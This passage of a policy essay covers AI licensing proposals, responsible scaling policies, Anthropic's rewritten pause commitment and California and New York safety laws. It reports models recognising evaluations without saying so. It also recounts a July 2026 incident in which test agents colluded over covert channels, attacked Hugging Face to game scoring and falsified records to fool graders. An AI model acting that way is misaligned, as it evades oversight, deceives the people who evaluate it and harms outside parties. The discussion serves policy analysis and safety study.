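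Neither scientist repeated the call for a six-month pause. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) asked for licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and a register of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have to document their safety analysis before training, before release and after release, and independent auditors would check it. He wanted closer scrutiny than governments apply to medicines, transport or nuclear power, and criminal penalties for building systems with dangerous abilities. A treaty and a UN agency like the one for atomic energy would extend the rules to other countries.

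Parts of this proposal were stronger than the letter Bengio had signed in March, although it looks like a retreat. He wanted governments to ban powerful systems that were "not convincingly safe", with no time limit. He also proposed strict rules or bans on developing very advanced AI by methods that might give it goals of its own, until there was clear evidence that the results were safe. His example was reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. ChatGPT's developers already used a form of it in the last stage of training, so a ban could have stopped the leading laboratories from building more advanced successors in the same way.

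Bengio told the senators that the right regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely, though he did not explain how he got this figure. That would remove 99 per cent of the risk, compared with the illustrative 10 per cent that licensing removed in the earlier comparison with a ban. It would lower his 2023 estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which would still mean 16 million expected deaths if the catastrophe were extinction. Regulation could hardly do so well unless it stopped companies from building the dangerous systems at all, so the estimate is more plausible for a licence that companies would often fail to get.

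In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) asked for a new agency that would license developers and register their hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He did not think this need be onerous, noting that an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open and that about 50,000 new restaurants open every year. Developers would have to withdraw any system that copied itself, broke into other computers or helped terrorists make biological weapons. They would also need a working way to shut down a system and all its copies.

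Russell expected these recalls to change how companies spend their money. A firm that had to withdraw its main product until it could show the fault would never recur might go bankrupt, so it would have good reason to understand its systems before selling them. To stop people who ignore the law, he suggested computers that run only programs with proof that they are safe.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, saw no conflict between a pause and licensing. In a statement on the hearing, it asked Congress both to create the legal and technical means to impose an immediate pause and to require licences for deploying powerful systems.

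### How a licence would work

Neither scientist laid out a full procedure, but their testimony contains most of the steps:

1. The law sets a threshold, so that small projects do not need permission. Bengio's register used a compute threshold, an amount of computing power used in training above which a rule applies. A developer can estimate this before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the system will be able to do.
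2. A company above the threshold applies for a licence and registers the system it plans to build.
3. The company submits evidence that the system is safe, and independent auditors check it.
4. The regulator refuses, approves, or approves with conditions, such as limits on what the system may do on the internet.
5. The company monitors the system and reports any failures. If the system breaks the rules, the regulator withdraws its approval and the company has to shut down every copy.

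The threshold in step 1 has the same weakness as a fixed ceiling on training. As methods improve, dangerous systems fall below it, so the regulator needs the power to lower it without waiting for a new law. Russell cited the speed of change as a reason to have an agency that can write its own rules.

Withdrawal works well for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. It is less useful once people have downloaded copies of a model, as they can when a company publishes it openly. It may be useless against loss of control, because people cannot recall a system that they cannot correct or stop. For that danger, the regulator has to get the decision in step 4 right the first time. Amodei told the hearing that testers would probably pass an unsafe system at least once, and perhaps repeatedly. He argued that this was why recalls were needed as well as tests, but on Yudkowsky's view of first failures,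 it is a reason not to approve systems that could escape human control.

### Licensing without a proof of safety

The main criticism of licensing is that step 3 requires something nobody can supply. An aviation regulator can examine a wing because engineers know what makes wings fail. In 2023 no one had comparable knowledge of AI, as the witnesses admitted. Russell wrote that researchers could not define a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems posing an existential risk, or identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. Amodei warned that if regulators could not measure the danger, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

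Whether licensing would halt the development of very capable AI systems depends on who has the burden of proof. A company may apply to build a system when neither it nor the regulator can tell whether people could control it. If the regulator must prove danger in order to refuse, the company gets its licence. If the company must prove safety, neither it nor any competitor gets a licence until researchers find a way to supply the proof. Russell accepted in his testimony that this second rule would act as a halt, writing that if a developer could not show that its system met the criteria, "so be it".

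This is a good answer to the criticism if the regulator keeps requiring proof. Blumenthal warned at the same hearing that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate. Russell estimated that investors were putting 10 billion dollars a month into companies trying to build human-level AI, far more than any agency could match. A regulator that refused every application from such companies would face constant pressure to accept less than proof.

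The easiest concession would be to ask whether a system does something testers can check, such as copying itself during a trial, instead of whether people can control it. Russell's minimum requirements are of this kind, and he described them as necessary but not sufficient for safety. A system could meet them all and still escape control later. A licence granted on those requirements alone would therefore not be a halt, though it is disputed whether better tests could be sufficient.

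Russell also told the senators that the standard for reactors had risen over time. He recalled that designers first had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, then once in a million, and later once in 10 million. Reactor engineers could start with the weaker standard because the world would survive an accident. If a first failure with superintelligence is fatal, developers would have to meet something like the final standard from the start.

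When a system is checked matters as much as the standard it has to meet. Russell and Amodei both proposed checks before release, but by then a company may already be using the system internally, or a thief may have copied it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a licence that covered only public release would not have applied. Bengio wanted a safety analysis before training as well.

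Proof is much harder to give before training, since there is no finished system to examine. The developer would have to argue from the design, as a reactor company does when it uses an approved type. Russell acknowledged that AI had no such approved design. A strict rule at that stage would therefore have stopped the training of more powerful general systems in 2023, which was Yudkowsky's main demand.

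| Proposal from 2023 | When it applies | What would let development proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | Before training | At least six months, with shared safety rules written in that time |
| Yudkowsky's essay | Before training | No stated condition |
| Bengio | Before training and before release | Convincing evidence of safety |
| Russell | Before release | Proof from the developer that the system meets safety criteria |
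| Amodei's testimony | Before release | A pass in a set of safety tests |
| Bourgon | Before anyone develops smarter-than-human AI | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and security against theft |

Bourgon's place in the table shows how close a strict licence is to a halt. As MIRI's chief executive, he asked Congress for an office with the power to license frontier development, and for compulsory evaluations in the meantime. He treated these as steps towards an international coalition whose members would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. MIRI therefore accepted licensing in principle but objected to relying on a licence that a company could get without solving the underlying problem.

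Licensing still differs from a moratorium. An American licensing law would not bind a laboratory in China, while Yudkowsky's moratorium would cover everyone from the start. Bengio and Russell both wanted international rules, but a country could begin licensing before the rest of the world agreed. Licensing is also easier to relax, because one sympathetic official could approve an application, whereas ending a moratorium would take a public decision. The advantage of licensing is that people can support it even if they disagree about how safe AI is. Those who think it is probably safe can expect developers to prove it soon, and those who disagree can expect them to fail.

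### Whether any country licenses frontier models

As of December 2026, no country requires developers to prove that people can control a frontier model before training or releasing it. China's rules come closest in form. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, but the checks mostly cover content, including politically forbidden material. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to notify regulators and manage the risks, but does not make them wait for permission.

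President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary national-security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). That same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers bypassed the models' safeguards. This was the first time the government had applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But an export licence governs who can obtain a model abroad, and a company does not need one to train or use a model within the United States.

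Several bills in Congress would go further. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block is weaker than a licence if developers can release a model unless officials act, because the government then bears the burden of proof. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would shift that burden to developers by requiring approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think this would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that officials already have an informal say over releases, despite the executive order.

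The Ban Superintelligence Act would step in earlier. Laboratories would need a federal permit to work on "advanced" AI at all, and a new department could adjust that definition as the technology improved (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December.

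## Evaluations and company commitments to stop

While legislators discussed licences, AI companies began writing their own rules about when to stop. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. A company with such a policy promises to add safeguards, or to stop, when evaluations show that a model has certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months.

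METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had been advising on the idea and explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It thought that good policies, widely adopted, would make a catastrophe much less likely than it would be under business as usual. But it did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and described them as a first step that companies worried about the risk could take on their own.

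### How a test result leads to a decision

In its original form, a responsible scaling policy works like this:

1. The company sets a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model too dangerous to handle with its existing protections.
2. It runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting close.
3. If the model has, the company must have stronger safeguards in place against misuse or theft.
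4. If those safeguards are not ready, the company stops training or releasing such models until they are.

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons is the best-documented example. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the rule's threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Evaluators cannot safely test this directly, so they use substitutes such as tests of biological knowledge.

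*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models had come to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results did not prove that the risk was high, since someone with good answers to biology questions may still be unable to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

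Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 without waiting for proof. The safeguards include programs that scan users' requests and the models' answers for dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who find ways around these filters, and better security against model theft. Anthropic did not have to stop because it could supply the safeguards at a reasonable cost.

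The timing of tests also matters, because a model can become dangerous between one evaluation and the next. Anthropic's first policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The tests were also meant to give warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose models become dangerous at 600 units and show the warning sign at 100. A model trained with 99 units would pass, but the company would have to test again by 396 units, when the warning sign would be visible and the model would not yet be dangerous. If models actually became dangerous at 300 units, the company could build a dangerous one before the next test.

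In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this sixfold margin, and that no current technique could predict the margin with confidence. It dropped the number from its policy. The company thought this posed little risk for models at the time, but said such predictions might become necessary later.

### The dispute of autumn 2023

The new policies appeared six months after the open letter calling for a pause. Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic and helped to draft its policy, called them "pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He also thought companies would accept limits on future models more readily than on existing products. He expected governments to make the policies compulsory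 later. Companies would then have to stop once a model might be able to take over, unless they understood its inner workings well enough to rule out deception. In his view, even people who wanted a permanent stop could get one by demanding conditions that no company could meet.

Critics answered that a company deciding for itself when to resume is under the same commercial pressure that made it race. They also disputed Hubinger's claim that careful engineers could already measure a model's abilities reliably, and Hubinger conceded that the claim was probably too strong.

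Paul Christiano supported responsible scaling policies, but in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) he wrote that voluntary action "isn't enough", because some companies would not adopt a policy and nobody would properly supervise those that did. He still thought the policies made regulation more likely by giving legislators existing practices to build on and making serious precautions normal. He said that a lasting, worldwide and well-enforced pause, covering chips as well as training, would reduce the risk further, but he did not want it to be the only option because it would be costly and hard to achieve.

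Christiano estimated that very good policies could cut the risk by a factor of ten, the same 90 per cent reduction as the illustrative ban in the earlier comparison with licensing. He assumed that governments would coordinate internationally to regulate AI, so the figure does not describe promises by a few companies. A sceptic guessed in response that even a strong treaty would only lower the risk from about 60 to 50 per cent, because a few years' delay would not be enough to solve the underlying problem. Christiano replied that if the problem turned out to be very hard, good policies would require a much longer pause. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether such rules would hold companies back for as long as the evidence warranted.

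Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI with the wrong goals would end up running the world if development continued on its course. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted the world to pause at once. But he feared that campaigning for this would produce only a partial pause, followed by faster progress than before.

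For example, a law might stop large training runs for three years while companies went on buying chips and improving their methods. If the added chips and the better methods each doubled a company's effective compute every year, the company could train a system with 64 times as much compute when the ban ended as it could before. Without the ban, it would have reached the same level in smaller steps and could have learned something from each. The danger grows with the length of the pause, and on the same assumptions a six-month pause would lead only to a doubling. Yudkowsky's shutdown would largely avoid the problem, because it covers chips and lowers the ceiling on training as methods improve.

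Karnofsky thought an American law against training systems beyond the existing level would probably do good even as a partial measure, without limits on chips, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He opposed a pause by executive order that the next president could easily cancel. He liked responsible scaling policies as a compromise because people who thought the risk was small or distant could support them too.

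Siméon Campos thought responsible scaling policies were a poor compromise. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he argued that they left out basic parts of risk management and gave a rosy picture of the danger. He compared them with ISO/IEC 31000, an international standard for managing risk, and found that they lacked proper risk thresholds. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable chance of harm, such as the nuclear regulator's one-in-10,000 goal for core damage. A capability threshold only describes what a model can do, so a company could follow its scaling policy exactly without deciding what chance of catastrophe it would accept.

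Campos wanted to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He thought "catastrophic scaling" would be a better description than "responsible scaling" if a company could not rule out a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Christiano partly agreed, writing that people could reasonably complain about private companies causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the dangers, but its policy still sets no numerical limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

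Karnofsky and Christiano both preferred a well-enforced global pause in principle, so they disagreed with the campaigners mainly about what governments would accept. Some campaigners also accused supporters of the policies of hiding their real views.

### What a test can prove

Even a company that intends to keep its promise to stop has to know when the promise applies. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, who wrote as researchers at MIRI, doubt that it can learn this from tests. (Barnett is not the Mechanize founder of the same surname.) In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they point out that completing a task proves a model has the ability to do it, but failing doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

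They give an example from computer security. In one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. A company with a danger threshold of 50 per cent would have wrongly passed the model on the first result.

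Hubinger argued in 2023 that better tools usually add little compared with building a larger model. The GPT-4 Turbo result is a clear counterexample, though one case does not show how often such jumps happen. Testers can also reduce the problem by working harder to get the best performance from a model. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for doing this, and began to track such gaps. But however hard testers try, they cannot prove that nobody will find a better technique after the model is in use.

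Predicting the abilities of the next model is harder still. Companies look for milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee that abilities will appear in that order, since one improvement in training could produce both kinds at once. A sudden advance in methods could also make any schedule of tests based on computing power unreliable.

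These weaknesses matter less for misuse by people than for loss of control. To judge whether criminals could use a model to make a weapon, testers only have to be better than the criminals at getting dangerous help from it. That is difficult but possible in principle, as long as nobody steals the model. But judging whether a system could escape requires knowing what it could do with its full abilities, which may be far more than testers can get it to do.

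Barnett and Thiergart share Häggström's worry that a model might recognise a test and hide its abilities. Researchers have proposed training models further on a task to reveal hidden abilities, but this requires examples of the task done well, and people have none for tasks beyond their own abilities. Another method is to give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. Testers learn something important if the model misbehaves, but if it behaves well, they can't tell whether it is safe or has recognised the test.

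Barnett and Thiergart want companies to keep testing, but with cautious limits, set well below the level that would seem dangerous if tests were reliable. A company that crossed one would halt until it could make a principled case for safety. They also want regulators to halt development if a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. On this view, a company has good reason to stop after an alarming result, but should not treat a reassuring one as a strong reason to continue. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, much as Russell's strict licence would.

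### What the tests have achieved

Defenders of evaluations can point to practical results. To comply with its own policy, Anthropic developed better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies have introduced similar ones. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was for the system to match all the outside participants in the company's reward programme combined, and it did so nearly three months early. These results support the claim that tests and company rules can reduce nearer dangers, but they are little help in judging whether such measures could contain a superintelligence, which would not need a malicious user to be dangerous.

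Evaluations might also supply the evidence needed for a halt. Barnett and Thiergart accept that worrying results can build support for restrictions. Christiano gave this point more weight, arguing that a pause would be much more feasible once people had strong evidence of dangerous abilities and of how hard they were to control. Without such evidence, few governments would close a large industry. If development had already stopped, the same evidence would help officials judge a company's claim that it had solved the problem and could resume.

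Tests have so far been much less persuasive than their supporters hoped. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the test results to persuade governments and competitors to act. In February 2026 it admitted that this had mostly not happened. The results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case, and governments had become more interested in competition and growth. A test may be good enough for a cautious company to act on and still not convince anyone else. This supports the campaigners' view that people should not have to wait for proof of danger, but it also leaves them without the kind of evidence that might persuade a sceptical government.

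### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic's original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

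| Version | Date | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards were inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Temporarily pause the training of more powerful models |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Neither train nor release models without adequate safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay highly capable models only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, with a clearer statement that it may also choose to pause at other times |

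In its current policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that any developer of very dangerous models make a strong case for their safety, but says it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations alone. It would still have to delay a highly capable model (roughly, one that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress) in two situations. If Anthropic clearly had the lead, it would have to wait until it could show that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until its lead was no longer significant. If all its main competitors could already show that they had contained this risk, it would have to wait until it could do the same.

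Neither duty applies in a close race between companies with weak safeguards, the situation campaigners fear most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. But it may go ahead with a model that adds to a high level of danger, on the grounds that competitors' models make much of that danger unavoidable. If this reasoning is a major part of the decision, the company's board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, and the company must explain its thinking.

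Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to provide without government help. RAND, an American research institute, has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

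The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One commenter on the post replied that this was more than an impression, since Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now saw any laboratory's safety promises as worthless.

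The timing of the rewrite also invited suspicion, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. The company changed its definition of that ability again in April and July 2026. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI merely keeps overall progress steady. For example, if progress would have fallen to a third of its usual rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the usual rate, then AI is making research three times as fast and the threshold still does not count as crossed. Anthropic argues that the rule should detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. That definition is coherent, but the limit does not bind Anthropic tightly if the company can redefine it as its models get close.

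The rewrite is strong evidence for the campaigners' view that companies will not reliably keep a promise to stop. It also supports the warnings from METR and Christiano that voluntary commitments would not be enough. It counts against Hubinger's plan, which depended on governments making the promises compulsory before competition weakened them. Anthropic's explanation also strengthens the case for a treaty, since a rule binding every developer would remove the fear of stopping alone.

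### Models that recognise tests

Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that a model might notice it was being tested. This was mostly a future problem then, but by June 2026 it was already happening. In the safety report on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 recognised evaluations or reasoned about being graded at rates that were "significant, and not always verbalized". A model may therefore treat a situation as a test without saying so in its written reasoning, and people who check only that reasoning will miss some of these cases. The reasoning had also become denser and harder to follow than in earlier models.

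This supports MIRI's doubts about reassuring results, and the company acknowledges in its current policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. But a model that recognises a test isn't necessarily cheating, since it might have behaved the same way anyway. Anthropic also discovered the problem through its own evaluations, which could detect some awareness that the model did not express. Defenders can fairly say that testing methods are improving too, though nobody has shown that they will improve as quickly as the models.

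### The July 2026 break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face began as an evaluation. In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures skill at breaking into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another. Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

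About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat, rather than steal the answers. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and agents given these tasks had a strong incentive to look for another way to pass.

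The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they tended to help other agents. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board while the attack was gathering pace soon took part. The investigators also examined roughly 1,300 records of the agents' actions and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them. These were mostly obvious trials, and the stated aim was always to fool the automatic scoring, not people. But the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

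The incident supports the critics of evaluations. The harm happened during the test, so a rule about releases, like licensing, would have come too late. In any case, about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The falsified records also weaken the assumption that testers can trust what they see. The behaviour had appeared earlier too, since OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May.

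It is weaker evidence that models will hide dangerous abilities. These agents wanted a higher score, so they had good reason to show their skills. Most of the agents that OpenAI started did not take part, although many may never have found the message board. For the test, OpenAI had also deliberately turned off some protections against hacking. Christiano had predicted that clear signs of danger would probably appear before a catastrophe, and this looks like one of them.

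How much anyone learns from such a sign depends on access. OpenAI set the period under investigation. It and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed earlier, and agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. There was so much material that the three investigators had to give much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR stands by its conclusions, but it disclosed that it needs good relations with AI companies and that fear of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A voluntary investigation can cover only what the company agrees to, which is a good argument for giving investigators legal powers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR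 wants fuller inquiries into how training produces such behaviour, which could take months. Anthropic has since begun to give some outside evaluators continuing access inside the company.

The incident changed at least one company's view of its own models. In its safety report on the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that models with the wrong goals would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations. Defenders can cite this as a case of evidence leading to a more cautious judgement. Critics can reply that Anthropic still released the models, which were better at hacking than any it had released before.

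On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed a new frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes this as a pause in general release, which would not by itself prevent the company from training more capable models or using them internally. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This casts some doubt on Russell's claim that investors would remove any chief executive who held back, at least for a delay this short.

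The delay shows that a company may stop for a while even after giving up its promise to do so, but not that it would accept a long halt. In the same month, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Campaigners for a halt instead want companies to stop now and resume only when someone has shown that AI can be developed safely.

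## State transparency laws, from California's SB 1047 to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Hubinger and Christiano had hoped that governments would turn company safety policies into law. In the United States, state legislators tried first, above all in California, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release models that were too dangerous, but the governor vetoed it. The two laws that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly require transparency. Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, but they do not need permission to proceed.

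### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

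Under SB 1047, a company would have judged the risk itself and gone ahead without official approval, so the bill did not require a licence. But the state could have sued the company for judging badly. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported SB 1047 in an open letter in August 2024. They called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it included no licensing and relied on companies' own assessments. Bengio and Russell had asked the US Senate for much more a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also backed the bill, so at least one group that wanted a pause was willing to work for a modest law.

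The bill passed both houses that month. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it in late September. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took too little account of whether a system was used in a risky setting.

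A small model trained on biology could indeed help someone make a weapon. The point is weaker for loss of control, because that worry is about general ability and the most capable general models have so far been among the largest. The same objection would also apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later with the same compute threshold. This suggests he vetoed SB 1047 more for what it demanded of companies than for which models it covered.

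### What the two laws require

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. Senator Scott Wiener then expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow their "trust, but verify" approach (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

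The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall mostly on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and that had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous abilities, what protections it applies and how it guards unreleased models against theft
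- follow that framework, and publish any important change within 30 days with a justification
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

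The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It lists the model evading human control as one way this could happen.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and bring the text close to SB 53. The final law keeps a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's law has a track record so far.

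| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and 100 million dollars in training cost | Mainly developers above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and 500 million dollars in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Bar on releasing a dangerous model | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | No; companies describe how they use outside assessors | No |
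| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million |

The fines are tiny for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. OpenAI took in that amount roughly every 40 minutes in 2025, when its revenue was about 13 billion dollars. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which for OpenAI in 2025 would have been about 390 million dollars. Fines under SB 53 could add up if a company broke the law many times, but a company that considered only the money would have little reason to delay a major model.

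Late amendments to California's bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

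### Complying with the law and carrying on

Advocates of a halt could object that a company can comply fully with SB 53 and still build the system they fear. Suppose a company's own staff conclude that a new model has a 5 per cent chance of escaping control and killing everyone. SB 53 would require the company to summarise this finding in the report it publishes with the model, but would allow it to release the model the same day. Yudkowsky and Soares think a risk of that size justifies closing the whole field.

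The company would break the law if its own framework ruled out releasing such a model. SB 53 thus turns a published promise into a legal duty, as supporters of responsible scaling policies wanted. But the company writes the promise and can change it. If Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company could still have removed it in February 2026, as long as it published the new version and its reasons.

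The law also sets no minimum safety standard and does not specify which tests a company must run. In 2023, MIRI asked Congress for compulsory evaluations as a stopgap until the government could license frontier development, but SB 53 includes neither measure. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

SB 53's definition of an incident is another difficulty, because a company has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Most industries learn from near misses, and aviation authorities collect reports of them for that reason. If the first serious loss of control might also be the last, as Yudkowsky argues, a duty to report it within 15 days would be useless.

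Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps, but the law's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who trains models and sees something alarming may fall outside it, although California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation.

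### The case for starting with disclosure

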